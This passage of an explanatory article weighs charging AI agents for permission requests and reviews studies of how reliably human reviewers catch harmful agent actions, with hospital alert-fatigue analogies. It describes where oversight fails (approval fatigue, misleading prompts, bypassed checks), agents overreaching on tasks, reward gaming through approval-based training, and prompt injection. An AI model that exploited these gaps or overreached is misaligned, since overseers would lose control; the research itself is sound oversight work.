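# Should AI agents pay a price for asking permission?

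## What does it mean to charge an agent for asking permission?

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text from text, connected to tools that let it act. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) includes running code and sending messages to other agents among these actions, and people also use agents to edit files, answer e-mail and buy things. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so designers often make the agent stop before a risky one and send an approval request to a person, called the reviewer, who allows or refuses it. Engineers call the point where the agent stops a human-in-the-loop checkpoint. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines this as a point where execution pauses for a person's permission, clarification or other input.

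Every request takes some of the reviewer's time and attention. Researchers who want agents to ask sparingly have tried charging them for each request by taking points off a score, deducting a unit from an allowance, or adding money to a bill.

### One request from start to finish

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user told an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in a software project. Some branches sit on the user's own machine and others on a server that a whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

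With manual review switched on, Claude Code first checks the command against rules that block some commands and allow others. If no rule applies, the program calls a function that gives the reviewer the tool's name and exact input, and execution stops. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the pause has no time limit. The reviewer has to read the command and work out which branches it would delete. They can then approve it, approve an edited version (for example, one that deletes only local branches), or refuse and give a reason. On many prompts they can also save a rule that lets matching commands run without asking next time, but only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. The command runs once the reviewer approves it. If they refuse, the agent receives the reason as text and can try something else.

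Here the rules triggered the request, and the model only chose a command that they covered. Models also stop on their own. Anthropic found that 11% of the times Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to get approval or confirmation before acting. A model that decides when to ask can avoid a charge by asking less, but if fixed rules trigger its requests, it can avoid the charge only by choosing different actions.

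The reviewer can also be automatic, meaning that a model or classifier decides in a person's place. Anthropic now starts most interactive Claude Code sessions in "auto mode", where a second model checks risky actions, though users can still choose manual review in the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), one reason for the change was that users approved 97% of the prompts they saw.

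### Cost and price

Request cost is the attention and time a request takes from the reviewer, plus the delay it adds to the task. It is easy to underrate because much of it falls on later requests, since even a harmless question can wear down the attention they need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards, which are programs that decide which of an agent's actions go to a person for review. One sends the reviewer five actions a day, and the reviewer reads each of them. The other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is tired and clicking by habit, so a malicious command deep in the pile goes through. This decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. Turan simulated it and did not measure it in people.

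Some requests burden people more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this burden by having a language model score each question. A question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged which had demanded more effort. Their non-tied judgments matched the score 75% of the time.

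Request price is what the designer charges the agent for making a request. The request has a cost whether or not anyone charges for it, and the designer can set the price at zero, equal to that cost, or far above or below it. The price is meant to make the agent's behaviour reflect a burden that falls on somebody else.

Over-asking means making requests whose expected benefit is smaller than their request cost. Under-asking means acting without a request when the expected benefit of review is larger than that cost. The expected benefit is roughly the chance that the action is harmful, times the reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful actions the reviewer refuses when asked), times the size of the harm.

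Suppose the branch deletion has a 2% chance of destroying work that would take ten hours to rebuild, and the reviewer would catch half of such mistakes. Review then saves six minutes on average, so the agent should ask if the request takes one minute to read. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a downloads folder and moves a generated thumbnail to the trash, from which the user can restore it for 30 days. If the chance of a mistake and the catch rate are the same, but a mistake takes one minute to repair, review saves only about half a second, less than the time it takes to read the request. The catch rate matters too. If fatigue lowers it to 5%, reviewing the branch deletion saves only 36 seconds, less than the minute spent reading, and the same request becomes over-asking.

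Real models err both by acting when they should hold back and by holding back needlessly. Pochampally gave ten models 156 short scenarios and compared their choices with the majority view of three annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where the annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 20.2% and 29.0%. The comparison is rough because the annotators were computer-science students who agreed only moderately with one another, and because holding back includes refusing outright as well as asking. Still, the figures suggest a problem with any uniform price for asking. It should reduce needless requests, but it will also discourage some needed ones.

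### Where the price can sit

A language model owns nothing and has no use for points, so a price can affect its behavior only through its training, the text it reads, the options the surrounding software allows, or the decisions of the people who run it.

The deepest of these is training. In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Putting a price on requests means subtracting something from that number. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward at each moment *t*, for a simulated robot arm learning to pick up cubes, as

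*r*ₜᵉᶠᶠ = *r*ₜ + *λf*ₜ − *cq*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is the reward from the task itself, *f*ₜ is the person's corrective feedback, *λ* sets how much that feedback counts, and *q*ₜ is 1 if the robot asks for help and 0 if it does not. The price is *c*. In their comparison of methods it was 0.05, against a reward of 1 for grasping the cube.

A penalty in the reward can also depend on the kind of question. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a model with simulated users and deducted 0.5 for each question that would require the user to do extra work, such as exploring the code. They deducted 0.1 for a question that the user had to think about and then could not answer. Questions the user could answer easily carried no penalty, and a run with no other kind of question earned a bonus of 0.05. On a test of finding the code that needed changing, the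 share of sessions with low user effort rose from 43.7% before training to 75.6% after it. When they trained without the bonus and deductions but kept the other parts of the reward, the share was 37.8%. So a penalty in the reward can greatly change how a model behaves, at least with simulated users. The penalty only lowers the model's score during training, but the resulting behavior continues in use without further deductions.

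A designer who cannot retrain the model can state the charge in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned one point and that consulting an expert would deduct a fixed number of points plus a charge for waiting. These points are only part of the exercise's scoring, so the charge, if it works, works as an instruction about how much the designer minds being asked. Models can follow instructions about asking very closely. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases for acting and on cases for asking, was at least 97%. A charge is harder to apply than such a policy because the model has to weigh it against its own chance of being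 right. All seven models in the main experiment of You, Jia and colleagues sometimes asked for help even when this guaranteed a lower score.

A request budget gives an agent a fixed number of requests for a given period. It relies less on the model's cooperation when outside software enforces it. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, an agent that has used up its allowance gets no answers to further optional questions and has to go on without them. The price of a question is therefore the loss of a later one, which hurts the user if the later question was the important one.

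The charge is in money when the provider bills the company or person running the agent. Claude Code offers a close parallel, though the charge there is for automatic review rather than a person's answer. The classifier that checks actions in auto mode uses tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter use. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for these tokens in August 2026, but still bills classifier requests on some other accounts. Such a bill doesn't reach the model unless someone writes it into the prompt or the reward. Otherwise, it changes the agent's behaviour only if the customer reacts by loosening the rules, switching review off, or choosing a model that asks less. People already loosen the rules to save themselves attention. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule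 letting shell commands run without a permission prompt.

### Free, flat or refunded

Wherever the price is applied, a designer can set it in three basic ways. The first is to make asking free. The second is to charge a flat fee and keep it whatever the reviewer answers. The third is to charge a fee but refund it in specified cases, such as when the reviewer refuses the action, which shows that the request was useful.

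The charge used by You and colleagues is a flat fee in this sense, since the model loses the points even if the expert turns out to be wrong. The scheme of Sun and colleagues is harder to classify. It has no formal refund, but it comes close to having one because the charge for a question depends on what happens when the user tries to answer it.

### Permission is not clarification

An agent can stop to ask a question because it lacks a fact or because it lacks the user's authority. Pochampally contrasts "Which of the two final\_report.pdf files do you mean?" with "May I permanently delete this file?" The first question asks for clarification. The second asks for permission, and it can arise even when the agent knows every relevant fact.

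A user can answer an agent's question without giving it permission to act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that may need the customer's reason for a cancellation before it can continue. Giving the reason does not authorise the cancellation. The system displays the exact action separately and waits for explicit confirmation, which covers that action once and lapses if the action changes.

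In practice the two overlap. Claude Code sends both through the same pausing function. Pochampally gave the same plain go-ahead to 227 questions from agents, of which only 120 were simple requests for permission. In the rest, the agents also offered alternatives, asked about timing, or requested information. After the go-ahead, the agents carried out the action in 97.5% of the simple cases, but in only a third of the cases where they had asked about timing.

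A price affects clarifying questions and permission requests differently. The answer to a clarifying question helps the agent complete its task, so if the agent is rewarded for completed tasks, that gain can offset the charge. An approval usually adds nothing to the result, because the agent then does what it would have done anyway, and a refusal may leave the task unfinished. If the reward counts only finished work, a permission request is a loss to the agent at any price above zero. The request can be worth its price only if the reward also counts the harm that a refusal prevents.

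Much of the experimental work on priced questions studies clarification or other kinds of help. The models tested by You and colleagues bought answers to multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues made users' requests vague so that the agent had something to find out, and Muraleedharan and Anamika's robot arm asked to be shown the right move. Zhang and colleagues come closer to studying permission, since their budget covers optional confirmations, but it exempts those that the customer-service rules require. These experiments can show whether a price changes how often a model asks, but they are weaker evidence on whether it would still ask before a dangerous action, when asking would probably gain it only a refusal. Turan and Pochampally study permission, but in their experiments the agent pays nothing to ask.

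## How carefully do people review requests from AI agents?

Approval requests protect the user only if the reviewer refuses the harmful ones. The catch rates in the worked examples above, 50% for a fresh reviewer and 5% for a tired one, were assumptions. Several groups have since shown people harmful requests and counted how many they refused. The results vary widely with how the researchers set up the task.

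### One dangerous command among routine ones

In the largest controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

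The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so on these figures a person checking behind auto mode would have stopped about one in twenty of its misses.

Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce a fall like this. But roughly five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the misses. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts, and others may never have intended to read them.

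The fall is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because Anthropic does not report randomizing how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous command. People who get through fifty prompts in a session may be the ones who click fastest, and they might have missed the command at the fifth prompt too. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have had to randomize when each tester saw the command and make sure that everyone reached that point.

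Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82.2% of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the testers may have judged, correctly, that nothing valuable was at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

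Anthropic also sells the alternative, auto mode, and published these figures to explain why it was making that mode the default. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepted on his weblog in August 2026 that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but he asked for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. His main worry was prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic itself wrote in an earlier article on auto mode that the switch is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The 13.6% is an average over paid testers, and a careful engineer guarding a production database could do much better.

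### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic's usage data come from people doing their own work. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, mentioned earlier, was up from 93% in March 2026. An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review requests. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, only slightly fewer than someone who approves everything without reading. Anthropic expects most prompts to be for safe, routine commands. The rise in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret, since users may have become less attentive or agents may have proposed better commands.

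Claude Code can also ask users to approve a plan, written in ordinary language, before it starts work. Users often refuse these plans. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Part of the gap exists because people have more reasons to reject a plan. They can turn down a clumsy or incomplete plan and get a better one back, but they have little reason to object to a command that lists some files. So the 39% figure suggests that people pay attention when a request concerns the direction of their work and is in terms they can judge, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step buried in a plan.

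*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% said because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with permission prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of risky action without close review.

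Many users have set up their tools to skip the prompts. About half of command-line users have written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules are broad. About 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users have to choose these settings, so the settings are better evidence than the approval rate that people find the prompts not worth their time.

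*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and links 105 of them to failures of user review. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because the collection includes only cases where something went wrong, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

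### Reviewers who expect trouble

People catch far more threats when they know to look for them. Alex Wauters, a software blogger, built a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine, but they missed 35.0% of those that reached outside the task, such as one that reads stored passwords for a cloud service.

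About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, but Wauters points out that threats are rare in daily work. Players saw a threat about every third command, which kept reminding them to check, while a developer may go weeks without seeing one. When threats are rare, a suspicious reviewer also refuses many more safe commands for each threat caught. Over 1,000 commands from the game, a reviewer who catches two thirds of threats and wrongly refuses one safe command in five would stop about 227 threats and 132 safe commands. If only one command in 1,000 were a threat, the same reviewer would refuse about 200 safe commands and still have a one-in-three chance of missing the threat. Few people would keep refusing that many safe commands, so they relax and catch a smaller share of threats.

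Players blocked too many safe commands, even in the game. They refused 45% of the time when the agent asked to delete a folder of build files, a routine step before a new build. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Two smaller experiments had no company's product at stake, and they also used a high share of bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the ones the task required and 40.3% of the overreaching ones.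 Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, they approved 32% of the overreaching ones.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 volunteers on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

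| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| Wauters | players of a browser game | about 34% | about 66% |

The comparison is loose, because each study used different requests and Yan's overreaching actions were mostly milder than a dangerous command. Still, participants in the three smaller-stakes settings refused bad requests three to five times as often as Anthropic's testers did, even though they had no real files or money to lose. The artificial setting therefore can't fully explain the 13.6%. A likelier explanation is that judging requests was the participants' whole job in the other three studies, while Anthropic's testers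 were trying to code and the prompts interrupted them. Most people who use agents are in the testers' position, so their catch rate in an ordinary session is probably closer to Anthropic's figure than to the game's, though somewhat higher because people take extra care with their own files.

### What the reviewer can see

Reviewers miss some problems because the request doesn't contain the information they need. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it had filled with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Even an attentive reviewer could not tell this from the request, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

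Each of the four groups of volunteers in that study saw a different display. Those who saw the ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut approvals to 43.3%, and also adding the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done cut them to 32.5%. Arranging the same facts to show how the earlier steps led to the current one brought approvals down to 24.2%, though the gap between the last two displays could be chance. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with the best display, and participants also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

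People do not always read the evidence on the screen. The command that players of Wauters's game missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has named "analyze". The log just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside address, but 64.7% of players approved the command anyway. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a clearer display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

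### Does care wear off over months?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents over a period of months. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, so approving one is closer to accepting finished work than to allowing a command. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between people's first tenth of reviews and their last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply growing more lenient towards everyone.

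Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than well-earned trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. That argument is not very strong, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and all four agents in the comparison received updates during the period. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and say they cannot rule out real improvement. The shift is also modest, at a quarter of a standard deviation according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a further analysis of reviewer habituation.

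In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is sensible if people can spot risky requests at a glance, but Anthropic's result suggests they often can't, since most testers let through a command that was clearly dangerous once read.

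People may review agents' work less carefully than they report. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people program with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more.

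Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this decline is inherent in the job, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge a request well, a reviewer needs attention, up-to-date knowledge of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying work. People maintain these by doing the work, which they now hand over to the agent. So the more an agent can do, the less prepared its reviewer is for the rare case that matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

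If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the training will reward whatever tired reviewers approve quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later agents then become harder to review well, and their approvals become even less reliable as evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. In response to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they agree that these would help but point out that a tired person still has to read them.

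The best supported claim is that reviewers' attention fades. For loss of skill, the paper relies mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and it presents the training loop as a possibility without measuring it. As one remedy, the paper suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer notices, which would also produce better evidence. Anthropic's vendor did this once per tester. A company that did it regularly would know its reviewers' catch rate and wouldn't have to guess it from how often they click "approve".

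### Would fewer requests get closer attention?

One argument for charging agents is that people will read each request more carefully if there are fewer of them. By Anthropic's figures, this benefit would be fairly small at most. Even if accumulated prompts caused the entire fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, keeping every reviewer as careful as they are early in a session would raise the average only from 13.6% to about 17%. For the branch deletion in the earlier example, which has a 2% chance of destroying ten hours of work, the expected saving from review would rise from 1.6 minutes to about 2.

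A price could produce a larger gain only by changing the mix of requests. If it removed mostly harmless ones, each remaining request would be more likely to matter, and reviewers might take it more seriously. Yan's experiment included a small test of this. For 44 participants, a model approved eight of the required actions by itself and left the other ten to them, including all seven that overreached. Overreach therefore made up 70% of the requests they saw, compared with 39% for participants who decided on everything. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching requests, no better than the 40.3% in the other group.

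Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and a 39% share of harmful requests is already far higher than developers see at work. Some participants may also have assumed that the model had vetted the requests they saw. A fairer test would use long sessions in which harmful requests are rare, and would randomly assign the number of harmless requests that accompany them.

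## What do hospitals and security teams show about too many alerts?

Doctors, nurses and security analysts answer automatic warnings day after day, and few of the warnings matter. The agent experiments lacked these conditions, which can reduce people's attention. Researchers call this decline alert fatigue.

The closest medical equivalent of an approval request is the drug-safety alert. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks it against rules about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and shows a warning if one applies. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the warning. Overriding a warning is like approving an agent's request, because in both cases a person could stop an action but lets it go ahead.

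### How often doctors override warnings

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts. The average override rate was 79.8%, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Many overrides are correct. The doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Some studies have therefore asked experts to judge whether each override was justified, and the results vary widely. O'Sullivan and colleagues found rates of inappropriate overriding from 3.2% to over 90%. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that experts approved of 29.4% to 100% of overrides. Part of the spread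 comes from the type of alert. Experts agreed with at least 63.4% of overrides of drug-allergy alerts in every study, but with at most 57% of overrides of alerts about older patients. A hospital's override rate is therefore a very poor guide to how many dangerous prescriptions get through.

A high override rate may simply mean that the alerts are poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a system that raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders in less than a year. Researchers checked 382 of the alerts against patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

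Researchers also lack an agreed way to tell whether alert fatigue is present. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also argue that a fatigued doctor would be expected to override all types of alert at similarly high rates. In one study they discuss, override rates varied considerably by type, and drug-interaction alerts had the worst record of inappropriate overrides even though they were not the type doctors overrode most often. Those doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, in which case clearer warnings would help them more than fewer alerts.

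Anthropic's test with planted commands is closer to what Ray and colleagues want than its approval rates are, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

### Three explanations and a test

People might respond less because they get too many alerts, because too few of the alerts matter, or because they keep seeing the same one, and each cause has a different remedy.

If the problem is the number of alerts, people are running out of attention, so any cut should help, even a random one. Hiring more people to share the alerts would also help.

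If too few alerts matter, people learn that warnings are usually wrong and treat the next one as probably wrong too. Cutting alerts at random would then achieve nothing, because the same small share of the remaining alerts would matter. The hospital would have to find and remove the irrelevant alerts, or show the important ones first.

People could pay less attention to even an important alert if they see it repeatedly. A hospital could stop asking questions the doctor has already answered, or redesign an old alert so that people notice it again.

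Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for signs of these effects in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records, from January 2010 to June 2013, contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for overdue vaccines or cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers compared the share of alerts each clinician accepted with how many patients the clinician saw, how many alerts appeared per visit, and how many alerts were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year.

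Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts. But with each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given one, which would take an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. Clinicians who got more than the typical 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, and the rest accepted 26.7%. Acceptance also fell by 10%, again in relative terms, for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. The drug alerts were less informative because clinicians accepted under 1% of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall.

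Much of the 30% figure could be arithmetic rather than evidence that the number of reminders alone wears people down. A clinician who gets 3.2 reminders per visit and accepts a fifth of them acts on about 0.64 per visit. If a visit leaves time for only that much, one more reminder lowers the acceptance rate to about 15%, a fall of 24%, even if the clinician reads every reminder as carefully as before. The clinicians with more reminders also had different patients, and the study could adjust for that only roughly. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by simple overload, though Ancker and colleagues suspect the cause is an unmeasured difference between patients.

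The finding on repeats is easier to interpret. Ancker and colleagues could not check a million alerts for usefulness, so they counted repeats as a stand-in for alerts that carry little information. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, and 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. The clinician had usually made up their mind, and the repeat gave them no reason to change it. So the second explanation, that too few alerts matter, accounts for at least part of the effect of repeats.

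The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance fell as people got used to them. It fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard with a different result. In that study, alerts asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

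A more recent example suggests that clinicians can keep heeding a useful alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of the warnings in every year from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of them when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, but only about 4% when the patient had not. The steady average could hide individual doctors who lost interest while new ones joined, but the large gap between the two groups of patients suggests that clinicians overrode the warning mainly when they had some reason to think the patient could tolerate the drug.

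### Alarms at the bedside

Nurses in intensive care face a heavier load. The monitors, breathing machines and pumps around each bed sound an alarm whenever a reading crosses a limit or the equipment fails. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, as many as 85% to 99% of these alarms are false or clinically insignificant. A nurse on duty responds to 150 to 400 alarms per patient, which takes 35% of their working time.

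Many of the alarms end before anyone could act on them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Monitors that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have spared the nurses most of these alarms, but they would also have delayed the alarm in a real emergency, which is dangerous for a newborn who has stopped breathing.

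*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that patients wear on the ward, covers 48 studies of alerting. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some nurses ignored alarms, and some wards switched them off or avoided them, much as many Claude Code users bypass permission checks. But we can't use bedside alarms to separate the three explanations, because the alarms are numerous, mostly irrelevant and repetitive all at once.

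### Sending fewer alerts

Better evidence comes from hospitals that changed their alerts and measured the result. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a children's hospital stopped showing irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, and the share that its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists read the alerts no more carefully than before. Suppose they used to override 93 of every 100 alerts and accept seven. If the hospital removes 50 alerts that they always overrode, they still accept seven, but now out of 50, so the override rate is 86%. The pharmacists still benefited, because they had fewer useless warnings to dismiss.

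Ancker and colleagues also describe a trial in which Baseman and colleagues sent public-health messages by e-mail, fax or text. With each additional message per week, the odds that a recipient remembered what a message said were 41% lower. The researchers randomized how the messages arrived but not how many each person received, so differences between recipients may explain part of this result. The result is also about remembering messages rather than acting on warnings.

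Training may also help. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared intensive-care nurses' responses before and after they received a manual on handling alarms. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, though other changes on the wards may have contributed. Even after receiving the manual, nurses silenced, ignored or were late to answer more than half of the alarms.

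### Making an alert harder to override

A hospital can also keep the same number of alerts but make them harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tried this at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in a randomized trial that began in August 2006. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial's design and why it ended early.

The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. For 985 clinicians, the software blocked orders combining the two. A message described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent one kind of pneumonia. Another 986 clinicians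 worked under the old policy, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk.

Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block and in 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group. The block worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the two groups still differed at the end.

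The ethics board had doubted whether the trial was fair to patients whose doctors would not get the block, and agreed to it on condition that the researchers look for unintended harm every month. They found four cases. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who should have had it preventively did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The board judged these failures serious enough to stop the trial. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, none of the four patients came to harm.

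If the clinicians with the block had behaved like the others, they would have given the desired response about 85 fewer times. The block therefore caused roughly one delay for every 21 risky orders it prevented. That may have been worthwhile, since bleeding on warfarin can kill, but Strom and Schinnar say that nobody can tell without checking what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

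The researchers would have counted it as a desired response if a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient needed. If designers of agent software made approval more laborious, for instance by requiring the reviewer to type a reason, refusals would probably go up. Some of the refused actions would be ones the user needed, and a designer who counted only refusals would likewise treat those as successes.

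### What security analysts say about their alerts

Large organizations often run a security operations centre, a team that watches the computer network and checks automatic alerts for signs of an attack. Much of the evidence on fatigue in these teams comes from analysts' own accounts of their work.

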